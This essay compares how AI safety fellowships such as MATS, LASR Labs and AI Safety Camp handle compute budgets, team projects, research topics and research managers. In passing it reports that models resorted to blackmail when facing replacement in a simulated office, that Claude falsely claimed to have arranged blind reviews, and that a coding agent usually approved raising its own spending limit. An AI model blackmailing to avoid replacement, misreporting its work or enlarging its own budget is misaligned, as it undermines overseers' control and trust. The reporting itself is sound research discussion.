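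Spending a week reviewing a $500 compute request makes little sense when a MATS fellow costs $1,600 a week in stipend, plus housing. The fellow may have other work to do while waiting, but requiring approval is still much easier to justify for large requests.

The best arrangement is probably an allowance for ordinary work and a reserve for expensive projects. MATS seems to have used something like this in early 2026, when fellows had a standard budget and could ask for more. The allowance can be a spending limit, so the program keeps whatever the fellow doesn't spend. The program still has to set aside the full amount, but a research manager who asks about compute each week can release some of it early.

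Fellows can waste money under any of these systems. Eight H100s left on by mistake from Friday evening to Monday morning cost over $2,000. Automatic shutdown would prevent this more reliably than an approval process, because the fellow presumably had a good reason to rent them on Friday.

### What a mentor at an AI company can share

Anthropic's and OpenAI's own fellowships mostly rule out access to unreleased models, even for fellows whose mentors work at the companies. OpenAI makes no exceptions, and neither did Anthropic's pilot. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic said fellows would "primarily" use public tools, which allows for exceptions, but it didn't describe any. MATS fellows with mentors at these companies are further removed from them than the companies' own fellows, and MATS doesn't list access to unreleased models among its benefits.

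A mentor can still suggest questions that matter inside the company, recognize a result that would be useful there, and warn that an approach is unlikely to work. Some of the most useful information is unpublished but not secret. The fellow in the early 2026 round would have pursued two ideas that other people were already working on, but learned about that work from other fellows at dinner.

Fellows can do a lot without internal access. In one project, Anthropic fellows gave 16 leading models from several companies access to email and sensitive information in a simulated office. Models from different companies resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or conflicting goals. Fellows could run this kind of test by sending text to the models and reading the replies.

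Research on a model's inner workings requires access to its parameters, which a commercial API doesn't expose. Anthropic fellows helped develop a way to trace some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer, then released the tool for use on supported open models. Findings from those models may not carry over to Anthropic's own, much larger models. Still, a company can adopt a fellow's method internally. One fellow's technique for quickly blocking new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) became a key part of Anthropic's protections.

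Using public models makes publication easier. Other researchers can repeat the experiments, and the company has less reason to hold back the paper. If a fellow's main result came from an unreleased model, the company would probably want to check what the paper revealed, and the check could outlast a 12-week program. A mentor could run the fellow's finished method on an internal model instead, but the fellow might not be allowed to report the results. However, public models may no longer be the most capable by the time the paper comes out, and fellows can't study how the company trained them.

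Restrictions on public models can also get in the way of safety research. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, so a fellow measuring its hacking ability might get a score that partly reflects an older model. Anthropic's own cybersecurity results for this generation are for Claude Mythos 5.2 instead. Security teams and life sciences researchers can apply for fuller access, but a fellow who needs it should find out whether they qualify before the program starts.

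### Coding agents and the balance with stipends

Organizers have said very little about whether coding agents should change how they divide money between stipends and compute. MATS, Anthropic and Constellation publish both amounts but don't say how much of the compute budget they expect fellows to spend on agents. According to *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, MATS planned to increase its compute budget to encourage more ambitious projects, which could involve agents or more processors.

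Compute budgets have risen relative to stipends at MATS but fallen at Anthropic. In summer 2026, MATS offered 80 cents of compute for each dollar of stipend. This rose to $1.60 in autumn and will be as much as $2.50 for technical fellows in winter 2027. Anthropic's ratio fell from about $1.10 in the 2025 pilot to 90 cents in summer 2026 because the stipend grew faster than the compute budget.

In early 2026, coding agents were a small expense for at least some fellows. MATS paid for the $200 monthly Claude Code subscription of the fellow quoted above, which was about 5% of a month's compute budget. But agents also let the fellow run more experiments, which used more compute. The number of simultaneous experiments was limited by the fellow's attention. The fellow could manage two at a time, but trying four led to critical errors in all of them. Claude, the Anthropic model behind Claude Code,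 also claimed to have arranged blind reviews when the file names gave away the answer.

That experience was with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to work for days, check its own results and coordinate more than a thousand other agents. If fellows can now trust agents with more of the work, each can make good use of a larger compute budget, and a program might do better with fewer fellows and more compute for each. Spending could also grow quickly. Doing the $10 run from the earlier example twenty times every working day would cost about $4,000 a month, or half the autumn 2026 budget at MATS.

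Fellows have little reason to notice such costs while the program is paying. Pike warns in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* that running agents in the cloud makes it easy to start many tasks at once and miss wasteful ones. At $10,000 a week, even the highest MATS budget would run out in 11 days.

Programs can't rely on AI agents to limit their own spending. Ramp Labs, the research arm of a company that sells spending controls, had a coding agent decide whether to continue each time it reached its token limit. The agent approved a larger budget 97% of the time when approval was the default, and 79% of the time when the instructions presented both choices neutrally. The reasons it gave depended more on the wording of the prompt than on the state of the work. A program that pays for agents should set a limit that the agent can't raise, and have a person decide whether the work is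 worth more money.

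## Individual projects or teams

A program can give each fellow a separate project or have several fellows share one. MATS mostly gives each fellow their own project, while LASR Labs puts fellows into teams of three or four that write a single paper. AI Safety Camp also uses teams, but a project lead recruits people to work on an idea the lead already has.

### From week 0 to a submitted paper

LASR Labs admits people individually, after a skills assessment and an interview. In week 0, participants compare projects and say which they would like to join, and staff match them into teams. Each team has a supervisor, often from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute or a university. LASR staff manage the program, run workshops on writing and engineering, and help with productivity. The teams then have 12 weeks to write and submit their paper. People therefore apply without knowing their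 topic or teammates, whereas MATS applicants at least know which streams they are applying to.

LASR Labs credits full-time teams with rigor and accountability, and its papers have done increasingly well. It reports that all five of its papers from 2024 were accepted at NeurIPS workshops, which are smaller events held alongside the conference and are usually easier to get into. It also reports that the main conference accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort and chose one for an oral presentation.

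The program began as AI Safety Hub Labs, which let participants work part-time and couldn't afford to pay them (AI Safety Hub, 2023). Even so, 22 people in five teams finished five papers in 12 weeks, and workshops or conferences eventually accepted four of them. So teams can produce publishable papers without being paid or working full-time, although AI Safety Hub may have chosen unusually capable people.

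### One fellow, one project

According to MATS, most of its fellows work on independent projects and agree on the scope with their mentor in the first few weeks. They share a mentor and an office with others in their stream, so they can ask for help without working on the same project. Some fellows collaborate, including the pairs that Neel Nanda admitted in winter 2023–24. Nanda chose these pairs mainly by their research sprint, so he had to judge two people from one piece of work.

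A fellow who owns a project has to notice when it is failing and decide what to do about it, which is good practice for developing research taste. In a team, the most confident member may make those decisions while the others run experiments. But a fellow working alone can spend weeks on a bad idea because nobody else knows the work well enough to object.

Individual projects make it easier for mentors to judge each fellow. Rocket and colleagues asked mentors what their fellows could achieve within a year if the fellows wanted to. Of 56 fellows, mentors thought 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. These are forecasts, but a mentor who has watched someone run a whole project has a reasonable basis for them.

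Working individually doesn't seem to produce many more papers per person than working in teams. MATS has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, and they have coauthored more than 160 papers, or about one for every three fellows. LASR Labs aims for one paper per three or four fellows. This comparison is rough because the MATS total includes work from extensions, and many recent fellows may not have published yet.

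### Teams under a project lead

AI Safety Camp had 159 participants and two staff in 2024, according to its *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024), so it depends on project leads to keep the work going. According to AI Safety Camp, some teams also have a coordinator, who schedules meetings and checks on tasks but otherwise does research like everyone else. Teams meet weekly, and members plan their own hours in between.

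AI Safety Camp (2025) lists teams of 3 to 23 people. A team of four has six pairs of people who may need to keep each other informed, and a team of 23 has 253. Many teams split up the work. One project with 16 people had four sub-projects, and a team of six studying how to automate research divided into three. In another team, the US members mostly did individual projects and met weekly to discuss them, which is close to how a MATS stream works.

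AI Safety Camp's average team size has changed over the years, which allows a rough comparison within one program. The table uses the camp's records of its online editions. The last three columns show average survey answers out of 5. Team sizes for 2023 and 2024 exclude the project leads.

| Edition | Members and teams | Average team size | Satisfied with own productivity | Likely to ask a teammate for help | Likely to ask someone on another team |
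|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 in 6 teams | 4.0 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 3.28 |
| 2021 | 22 in 12 teams | 1.8 | 3.32 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 2022 | 45 in 13 teams | 3.5 | 3.53 | 4.21 | 2.74 |
| 2023 | 65 in 16 teams | 4.1 | 3.50 | 4.06 | 2.50 |
| 2024 | 122 in 29 teams | 4.2 | 3.48 | 4.11 | 2.50 |

In 2021, the average team had fewer than two people, so some participants probably worked alone. Participants that year were almost exactly as satisfied with their productivity as those in 2020, when teams averaged four. However, the 2020 edition lasted ten days and the 2021 edition four months, and only 19 people answered each survey. The figures show no sign that team size had a large effect, but they can't rule out an effect.

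The last two columns suggest a drawback of teams. Participants would readily ask a teammate for help, but became less willing to approach anyone else as the camp grew. Someone who wants to meet many researchers may get less out of a large online program than its size suggests.

### How much faster a team can go

Four people rarely finish a project four times as fast as one. Suppose a project would take one fellow 12 weeks, including four weeks on steps that people can't usefully share, such as working out what one result means before planning the next experiment. Four people could split the other eight weeks of work and finish it in two, so the whole project would take them six weeks rather than three, plus time for meetings.

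The team can still use the six weeks it saved to check its results. A camp team of four did something similar in 2025, submitting a workshop paper on detecting deception in language models after about a month and a half, then spending two months on further experiments.

Some research questions are easier to divide among teammates than others. A 2023 AI Safety Hub team compared 17 ways of specifying a task for an AI system and worked out which could express tasks that others couldn't. Each member could presumably take some of the comparisons. The search for a new concept is much harder to divide, because nobody knows in advance what the parts are.

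### An hour each or two hours together

In summer 2023, MATS had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, an average of four fellows per mentor, according to Rocket and colleagues. Suppose a supervisor with four fellows can either give them individual projects or put them on one team. With individual projects, the supervisor meets each fellow for an hour a week, the minimum in the MATS (2024) call for applications. With a team, the supervisor meets all four together for two hours a week. Each fellow works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks.

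| | Four individual projects | One team of four |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's hours per week | 4 | 2 |
| Supervisor's hours over 12 weeks | 48 | 24 |
| Supervisor's hours per project, per week | 1 | 2 |
| Meeting hours each fellow attends, per week | 1 | 2 |
| Supervisor's hours per fellow, per week | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fellows' hours per project, per week | 40 | 160 |
| Fellows' hours of work per supervisor hour | 40 | 80 |

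Suppose four full-time fellows could either have individual projects and each meet the supervisor for an hour a week, or work as a team and meet the supervisor together for two hours. The team takes half as much of the supervisor's time, and its project gets twice as many hours of advice. Each fellow also spends twice as long with the supervisor, although only about half an hour of that concerns their own part of the work. But the supervisor has to keep up with 80 hours of work for each hour of meetings, instead of 40, so mistakes may be easier to miss.

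Halving supervision time matters because supervisors have other work. Of the mentors surveyed in winter 2023–24, 95% said an additional fellow would have taken time from their own projects. A supervisor could look after two teams, or eight fellows, in the four hours that individual projects take.

Individual projects look better if the goal is to produce as many papers as possible. The supervisor spends 24 hours on the team's one paper and 48 hours on up to four individual ones. Even if two of the four fellows never finish, individual projects still produce one paper per 24 hours of supervision, the same as the team. The team's paper may be better, since four times as much work goes into it.

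Many mentors give more than an hour a week. The median MATS fellow that winter reported spending two hours a week communicating with their mentor, and the average was three. A mentor who spent two hours with each of four fellows separately would need eight hours a week. Supervisors can also combine team and individual meetings. At the 2025 camp, Abram Demski gave a talk to a team of four most weeks and also met each member individually. This arrangement helps everyone but doesn't save the supervisor any time.

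### Whose name goes first

Working in a team makes it harder for fellows to show employers what they can do by themselves. A team of four has one paper, and only one member can be listed first. In machine learning, readers usually assume that the first author did most of the work, though teams can add a note saying that several authors contributed equally. A fellow with an individual project will usually be first author of any paper that results, but the project may not lead to one.

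Team members don't always become authors. All four members of Demski's team helped revise a paper on his research agenda, and two became coauthors. That may have been fair, but people joining a team should find out early what they would need to contribute to be named on the paper. A short statement of who did what and a reference from a supervisor who met the team every week would also help employers judge each person's work.

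Programs could instead grade individuals. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Steiner considered this for the camp but thought public grades would create bad incentives and hurt feelings for little gain. The camp's coordinator replied that organizers had discussed evaluating participants early on, so that they could recommend the best to senior researchers, but decided against it because people might feel watched and compete to display their own work. Greater efforts to identify the best individuals give participants less reason to help their teammates.

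Sharing credit doesn't seem to prevent LASR alumni from working in the field. LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, while MATS says about 80% of its alumni now work directly in the field. The figures measure slightly different things, and the programs admit different people, so the difference isn't evidence that working in teams is better for careers.

### When a team loses someone

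Teammates who disagree about the direction of a paper have to settle it, and a member who does little work leaves more for the others. Fellows with individual projects can also come into conflict, and MATS staff have had to help resolve such conflicts, but a MATS fellow who strongly dislikes someone in the same stream can usually continue their own project.

AI Safety Camp's records for 2024 list 29 teams, five canceled projects and two that split. Of the 122 members who joined, 108 stayed to the end. The records don't include reasons, and people may have left because of illness or a new job rather than conflict. LASR Labs hasn't published comparable figures.

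Losing the lead is a particular risk at the camp, because the lead usually came up with the project. AI Safety Camp (2023) describes a team whose lead fell ill at the start and later often had to put other commitments first. The 11 participants still pursued six projects on new ways of working with language models, with regular advice from an outside collaborator. GPT-4 wrote most of the team's summary, so its praise for their efforts is weak evidence, but six projects are a reasonable result.

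That team was large and its projects were fairly separate. Four people working on a single question that only the lead understood would have had more trouble. To reduce the risk, AI Safety Camp considers whether a project's lead is likely to follow through before accepting the project. LASR teams depend less on any one member because they also have a supervisor and program staff. If one of four people leaves, the team loses a quarter of its labor but can still finish a smaller paper. When a fellow with an individual project leaves, that project usually ends, but other fellows' projects continue. In 2022, one AI Safety Camp team consisted of a single person, and its project stopped.

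### What participants say

Participants seem to like individual and team projects about equally. LASR Labs reported an average rating of 9.25 out of 10 and a net promoter score of 75 for summer 2024, and MATS reported 9.2 and 74 for winter 2023–24. MATS's average rose to 9.4 in the latest program before its January 2026 call for applications. AI Safety Camp averaged lower, at 8.3 in 2024, but it is also part-time and online.

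One LASR participant wrote that teamwork was enjoyable and allowed "faster progress", and another learned a lot from teammates and a very hands-on supervisor. Steiner's interviewees at the camp also liked working in groups, but got surprisingly little from their mentors, most of whom put in few hours. Teammates may matter most when a supervisor has little time.

No program has published a direct comparison of individual and team projects. A participant in the 2021–22 AI Safety Camp wrote in a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they got more out of MATS, which didn't surprise them because MATS is full-time and in person. MATS could run a better test within its own streams. If a mentor had eight fellows who were happy with either arrangement, MATS could randomly assign four to a team and four to individual projects. After several rounds, it could compare the two groups'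 papers, the hours the mentor spent on each group and the jobs the fellows later got.

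## Who chooses the research question

Some mentors assign the research question, even to fellows who have a project to themselves. Other fellows propose their own question and need a mentor only for advice. Between these extremes, a mentor may offer a list of questions to choose from, or start with a broad area and work out a question with the fellow. The table shows where several programs fall.

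| Program and role | Who supplies the question | When the fellow settles on it |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR fellow | Mentor | When applying |
| AI Safety Camp team member | Project lead | When applying |
| LASR Labs participant | Participants choose from a handful of projects | In week 0 |
| Anthropic fellow | Mentors pitch ideas, fellows choose and shape them | Early in the program |
| MATS fellow | Varies by mentor, most often joint | Usually in the first few weeks |
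| GovAI fellow | Fellow, with a supervisor's guidance | After about two weeks of exploring |
| AI Safety Camp project lead | Lead, with comments from organizers | Before recruiting a team |

### A list of projects or a choice of mentor

In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), who applied to several programs, explains that SPAR applicants choose projects, while MATS applicants choose mentors and either propose a project or settle on one after they get in.

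For spring 2026, SPAR listed 137 projects, each with its mentors, a description and theme tags. In one, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted fellows to look inside AI models for patterns that signal deception or power-seeking, so that a safeguard could stop a harmful action before the model takes it. Applicants knew the question and the method before applying.

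A list like this suits applicants who know what interests them, and it lets mentors recruit for the exact skills a project needs. But applicants compete for individual projects, and SPAR warns that popular ones fill fast because mentors review applications as they arrive. Two equally good applicants can have very different chances if one likes a popular question or applies a week later. Mentors also have to describe the project before they know who will do it, so they can't design it around a fellow's strengths.

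MATS leaves the decision to its mentors. In winter 2023–24, mentors most commonly "shaped" their fellows' research, according to Rocket and colleagues. Some had more control, assigning topics or offering a list to choose from. A group of mentors at New York University let fellows choose one of the mentors' projects or propose their own, as long as it matched a mentor's interests.

A mentor's part in shaping the question can range from debating it every week to giving occasional approval. One fellow said their mentor's light involvement was great for "intellectual freedom and exploration" but would have liked more involvement. Another fellow had one mentor who wanted to concentrate on the code and leave high-level questions aside, and a second who left the direction so open that the fellow felt mostly alone. This fellow realized too late that they and the first mentor had different expectations,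 which a conversation in the first week might have revealed.

### How AI Safety Camp changed its mind

AI Safety Camp has tried several of these arrangements. At the first camp, held in Gran Canaria in 2018, participants proposed the topics and formed teams around the most popular ones. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, had been looking for other AI safety researchers to work with. The organizers also saw a shortage of experts who could train newcomers, so a camp without teachers suited them. Participants prepared online for about six weeks, then spent ten days together.

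The organizers accepted 25 people on the condition that they found a team, so applicants didn't know whether they could keep their places. One team of five split in two because its topic seemed too small for five people. Advisers were also hard to find. Senior researchers were slow to answer emails, so organizers who waited until they knew the topics might not hear back in time. If they wrote earlier, they would contact many people who specialized in something else.

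Still, within about a month, one of the five teams working on the participants' topics had funding to continue and another was writing a paper. But many participants were already junior researchers, so this is weak evidence that complete beginners can choose good topics.

By the 2022 edition, mentors rather than participants proposed the research topics. Participants worked on open problems under the supervision of mentors such as John Wentworth and Beth Barnes (adamShimi, 2021, *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!*). The most likely reason for the change is the trouble with advisers in 2018, since organizers don't have to find an expert afterwards for a topic that a mentor proposed.

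This arrangement makes the camp depend on established researchers, and Charlie Steiner's interviewees found that most of them had few hours to give. In 2023, AI Safety Camp instead offered preselected projects, each under an experienced research lead. For the 2024 edition, it invited people to apply with their own projects and told them that a project would be "totally in your hands". Leads also began to review applications for their own teams, and organizers helped only if a project received an overwhelming number.

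The best explanation for this last change is probably that AI Safety Camp doesn't compete for mentor time, as its organizers told funders. Leads are easier to find than well-known mentors, and they give projects much more attention because the camp requires them to take an active part in the work. Letting leads recruit their own teams also saves work for the camp's small staff.

The organizers also have some say in the question, because they comment on every proposal. AI Safety Camp calls this feedback the biggest bottleneck in its system. For the 2025 edition, leads applied in September and revised their proposals with the organizers in October. Team members could apply from November, and work began in mid-January. The next edition's calendar is similar, with team applications open from 13 to 29 November 2026, according to Larkin.

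AI Safety Camp says leads can submit an unfinished proposal and don't need an original idea. It may also share drafts with trusted advisers. The research question is therefore mostly chosen in the autumn, before the three months of project time begin. This timing is sensible, although the lead has to plan without knowing who will join.

Only about one participant in five gets this practice, because the rest join a project that a lead has already planned. Team members choose from a list of projects much like SPAR's, but with more unusual options. For 2024, the camp accepted a project called "Lawyers (and coders) for restricting AI data laundering", which few machine learning researchers would have thought to offer.

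### Whether GovAI now guides its fellows more

GovAI has changed how it describes fellows' projects in London and Washington. Its *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) and *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) both describe fellows as conducting a research project "of their choice". In October 2026, the *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) replaced those words with "under expert guidance", and the *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) did the same.

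This looks like a change in wording rather than policy. The 2025 fellows also had supervisors, whom GovAI thanked for their guidance. In 2026, GovAI still wrote that some fellows had moved into entirely new intellectual territory while others had extended their previous work. That would be an odd way to describe people whose supervisors had assigned their topics. GovAI may just want to make clear that fellows get help. It could settle this by publishing how many fellows in each round took up a question their supervisor had suggested.

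### Saving weeks or learning to choose

Assigning fellows a research question saves time at the start. If each of the 63 MATS fellows in winter 2023–24 had spent two weeks choosing a question, they would have used a combined 126 weeks, about as much time as 13 fellows had in the ten-week main phase. Assigning questions wouldn't save all of that time, because fellows would still have to read the background and understand why their question matters.

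The larger benefit may be avoiding a bad topic. A mentor often knows which ideas have already failed, who is working on the same thing, and whether a project could produce a result in three months. A beginner can spend weeks finding out any of this. The mentor may also help more when the question is part of their own research. Advancing their particular projects was among the most common benefits that mentors reported to Rocket and colleagues.

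But a fellow who never chooses a question doesn't practice the skill an independent researcher needs most. MATS includes choosing questions in its definition of research taste. The need for this skill becomes obvious after the fellowship, when applicants for grants have to explain why their projects are worth funding. It is even greater in the MATS Residency, which is for people who already have their own research agenda.

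MATS's survey offers a little support for this reply. Fellows rated their improvement in depth, breadth, taste and constructing a theory of change. They reported the smallest gain in constructing a theory of change, at 1.25 points out of 10, and a slightly larger one in taste, and these are the two skills closest to choosing a question. Perhaps fellows improved less in them because mentors made many of the important choices, though both skills may also take longer to learn. MATS could investigate this by comparing fellows whose mentors assigned topics with fellows who proposed their own.

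It is also unclear how much a fellow learns from choosing one question. A single result is weak evidence of whether the choice was wise, because a good question can fail through bad luck and a mediocre one can produce a tidy paper. A fellow who proposes a question in week two and abandons it in week nine has spent seven weeks on one lesson.

There are quicker ways to practice choosing a research question. Neel Nanda's remote training before the winter 2023–24 round included live sessions in which he did research and brainstormed open problems, so trainees could see how an experienced researcher judges ideas. Any mentor could also ask a fellow to rank ten possible questions, then discuss where the mentor's ranking differs. That would take an hour or two and give the fellow ten judgments to learn from instead of one.

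For a first project of about three months, a short menu or a question worked out with the mentor seems better than leaving the choice entirely to the mentor or the fellow. The fellow has to compare options and defend a choice, while the mentor can rule out hopeless options. Fellows who arrive with research experience and a question they have thought about for a year gain less from a menu and mostly need a mentor who will tell them early if the idea is bad.

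### What fellows have to choose from

Even fellows who choose their own question are limited by which mentors the program has recruited. MATS selects mentors first, then looks for fellows who meet the mentors' specifications. In selecting mentors, it considers how much their agendas are likely to reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts think of those agendas, and whether supporting them could open up new approaches. It aims for a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that the program can succeed even if some agendas fail.

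The winter 2023–24 mentors represented ten research agendas, but 52% of the final presentations featured interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Rocket and colleagues planned to reduce its dominance and to support mentors in AI governance. They estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers, so a cohort of about 60 fellows was equal to 12% of it. If a program that large favors one style of research for several rounds, it can change what the field works on.

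In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (posted December 2026), Pranjal Garg also treats projects as bets. After reading project descriptions while applying for research positions, Garg wanted to know which research areas the field was betting on in training its next researchers. To find out, Garg collected the public lists of projects and mentor streams from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labeled each entry with its research themes.

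Counting the streams and projects that programs list under each theme is a good way to find out what newcomers can work on, but the entries differ greatly in size. A MATS stream may have several full-time fellows and more than one project, while a SPAR project may have one person working five hours a week. SPAR also lists far more entries than AI Safety Camp, which had 27 projects in its 11th edition, so an unweighted count will mostly reflect what SPAR's mentors want to study. Weighting each entry by the number of fellows and their hours would better show how much work each theme receives.

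The four lists also come from different kinds of people. The themes at MATS reflect the interests of established mentors, while those at AI Safety Camp come from leads who may be only a year into a PhD. Comparing the two could show whether newcomers choose different questions when nobody more senior chooses for them. The comparison would be imperfect because the camp's organizers decide which proposals to accept, and they explicitly welcome projects on stopping or pausing AI development, which may attract leads interested in that.

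## Research managers

Once a fellow has a research question, the mentor may have only an hour or two a week to help. They spend most of that time on the research itself, such as whether an experiment worked and what to try next. This seldom leaves much time for the mentor to learn that the fellow is sleeping badly, has fallen out with a teammate or keeps putting off a grant application.

Fellows need their mentor's endorsement to get a MATS extension, and grantmakers may want the mentor's opinion too. Rocket and colleagues say this can discourage fellows from telling mentors what is going wrong. A fellow who has lost three weeks to a bug needs help quickly, but may prefer to fix it alone so there is something to show at the next meeting.

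### From optional coaching to weekly check-ins

MATS first dealt with this through coaching. Fellows could book individual sessions with a team called Scholar Support to plan their research, talk about careers or work out how to get more done. The coaches also helped fellows prepare for mentor meetings and resolve conflicts with one another. They didn't tell the mentors what they heard, and usually didn't meet them.

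Because the sessions were optional, some fellows used them far more than others. In summer 2023, 10 of the 60 fellows accounted for half the hours, and 11 never booked a session. Two fellows with the same mentor might also see different coaches, so nobody would necessarily notice if both were stuck waiting for that mentor's comments.

That autumn, MATS tried another approach with the fellows of Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, during their extension. A staff member met each fellow every week, whether or not the fellow had asked for help, and asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much compute the fellow was using and would need, and whether the fellow had any feedback for Perez. Perez got a weekly report on the fellows' progress and problems.

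Perez said the notes were adding "almost all of the value" of one-on-one check-ins, and wished MATS had started sooner. For the winter 2023–24 round, MATS made this its main form of support and called it research management. In the comments on the retrospective, one staff member said it seemed to work better because research managers offer help to everyone in a stream, while coaches had waited for fellows to come to them with a problem.

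But the reports to mentors weaken the protection that Scholar Support offered. If a fellow admits to a research manager that the project is in trouble, the manager also reports to the mentor who judges the fellow. MATS said it would summarize fellows' progress for mentors only with the fellows' consent, and Perez's fellows could edit the reports before Perez saw them. In *About my Job*, a former research manager at MATS in London describes removing anything sensitive from the notes sent to mentors.

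These precautions help, though a fellow who refuses consent may worry that refusing will look bad. Fellows may be safer taking personal problems to the community manager, since MATS tries to keep that role separate from evaluation.

### What fellows and mentors thought it was worth

Of the 56 fellows who filled out a survey at the end of the winter round, 92% had met with a research manager at least once. Rocket and colleagues asked both fellows and mentors how large a grant would have been just as good as all of the meetings together. About 15 mentors answered, judging from the average and total of their answers.

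| | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Median value | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Average value | $1,711 | $5,900 |
| Total value | $95,810 | $88,000 |
| Median increase in amount accomplished | 10% | 10% |
| Average increase in amount accomplished | 14% | 12% |
| Median productive hours gained | 10 | 4 |
| Total productive hours gained | 1,200 | 130 |
| Likelihood to recommend, out of 10 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Net promoter score | 23 | 7 |

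Two of the fellows' answers don't fit together well. Ten percent more work over a 400-hour program would be worth 40 hours, but the median fellow reported gaining only 10. Perhaps managers mostly helped fellows make better use of the same hours, for example by talking them out of an experiment they wouldn't have learned much from. Fellows may also find both numbers hard to estimate.

Fellows described very different kinds of help from their research managers. One got help setting up cloud computing. Another fellow's manager kept asking what was slowing them down, and the fellow realized they were almost constantly short of sleep. A third credited their manager with resolving major problems within a group.

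Mentors mainly valued research managers for telling them things they would otherwise have missed. One switched from group to individual meetings because of feedback fellows had given the research manager. Another learned of small doubts and dissatisfactions in time to deal with them at the next meeting, and thought they would otherwise have noticed them much later or not at all.

Fellows had liked Scholar Support about as much as research management. In summer 2023 they were equally likely to recommend it, at 7.9 out of 10, and valued it at a median of $750. Those answers came only from the 82% of fellows who had chosen to book a session, so it is mildly encouraging that research management did as well with a wider group. The change probably helped mentors more than fellows, since mentors had received no reports before.

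### Whether it was worth the salaries

Together, fellows and mentors valued research management at $183,810. Rocket and colleagues don't say how many research managers MATS had that winter or what it paid them. The closest published figures are from a year later, when MATS advertised the job at $44 to $62 an hour for about 17 weeks. Managers would spend up to 10 to 15 of their 40 weekly hours on other projects, such as selecting applicants.

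At the midpoints of both ranges, a manager spends 27.5 hours a week on fellows and mentors and earns $53 an hour, which comes to about $24,800 over 17 weeks. If insurance, meals and payroll taxes add 25%, the cost is about $31,000 per manager. The table uses that figure for a cohort of 63 fellows.

| Research managers | Fellows per manager | Staff cost | Reported value per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
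| 5 | 12.6 | $155,000 | $1.19 |
| 6 | 10.5 | $186,000 | $0.99 |
| 8 | 7.9 | $248,000 | $0.74 |
| 11 | 5.7 | $341,000 | $0.54 |

MATS probably had around five or six research managers. Scholar Support had five coaches the summer before, and MATS had only eight full-time staff at about that time. If that guess is right, the people who used research management valued it at roughly what it cost.

However, MATS also runs the program for the research it produces, and it was spending about $35,000 on each fellow, not counting staff time. If fellows really accomplished 14% more on average, that was worth about $4,900 per fellow to MATS, almost three times the value that the average fellow reported. For 56 fellows, the total would be $274,400. Adding the mentors' $88,000 brings it to $362,400, enough to pay for even the 11 managers in the last row.

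The figures may also overstate what research managers are worth. Fellows may exaggerate the value of a manager who has been kind to them for ten weeks, and a minority of high answers make up much of the total. If every fellow had given the median answer, the fellows' total would have been $56,000 instead of $95,810. Research management looks like a reasonable purchase on these figures, but they are too rough to show that MATS should hire one manager for every six fellows rather than one for every 12.

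MATS has since moved towards the lower ratio. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager there, says that a manager typically has about six fellows, and that fellows estimate on average that they get 18% more done because of research management. Six times 18% is 108%, so by this estimate each manager adds slightly more than one fellow's work. Filan thinks it is plausible, but not obvious, that the numbers can be taken at face value.

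An extra fellow would also cost about as much as a manager. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), an advertisement for staff to start in January 2027, offers $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley, or $43,000 to $60,000 for each of three rounds a year. For winter 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and up to $8,000 a month for compute (twice that on technical tracks), and also pays for housing, meals and travel. The choice therefore depends on how each person would affect mentors' time. A new fellow needs at least an hour of a mentor's time every week, while a good manager saves mentors time.

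### Who got less out of it

One experienced researcher who worked alone didn't need help to stay on track. They found the manager's ideas for the midterm research plan useful, but thought the meetings were otherwise not a great use of time. Much of a manager's help is setting goals and following up on them, which experienced researchers have usually learned to do for themselves, so shorter or less frequent meetings might suit them better. The former London manager says some fellows already wanted little more than a brief weekly check-in.

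Of the mentors who worked with a research manager, 40% suggested that the manager could have more research experience. A manager without that experience can ask what the fellow plans to do next, but may not realize that the planned experiment can't answer the fellow's research question.

The former London manager doubts that the job always requires deep technical knowledge. They found they could often help by discussing "The Project With Alice" in the abstract, asking the fellow about priorities, uncertainties and how the collaboration was going. But they also say that challenging fellows' plans took conscious effort, and that too much support with too little criticism early on can lead a fellow to run uninformative experiments. This last point supports the mentors, because it is hard to tell a fellow that an experiment is uninformative without understanding it.

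MATS took the complaint seriously. It expected to hire three or four more managers for summer 2024 and said prior research experience would be a key factor. By 2026 it was asking for two to five years of experience across several fields, which can include technical research, project management or mentoring. MATS can therefore still hire managers who haven't done research, although it lists a PhD or similar experience as desirable.

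A commenter on the retrospective worried that research managers might do too much. Researchers need to be able to "manage up", which means keeping a supervisor informed and getting what they need from that supervisor. If the manager writes the weekly report, the fellow gets no practice at this. The commenter suggested that managers gradually hand the reports over to fellows.

A staff member agreed that the skill was important but was reluctant to spend much time on it during the main phase, when fellows are already rushing to finish a project. The staff member preferred a workshop near the end or practice during the extension. This seems too cautious. A fellow could write five lines before each check-in and let the manager correct them, which might save time. It would also give fellows more control over what their mentors learn about them.

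### Why mentors don't do it themselves

Every mentor who answered thought they could have provided at least some of what the research manager did, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time. Fellows were asked whether their mentor, if given as many extra hours for them as the manager had, would have agreed to spend those hours on them. Only 7%, or about four people, thought their mentor probably or certainly would have done so and done a better job than the manager.

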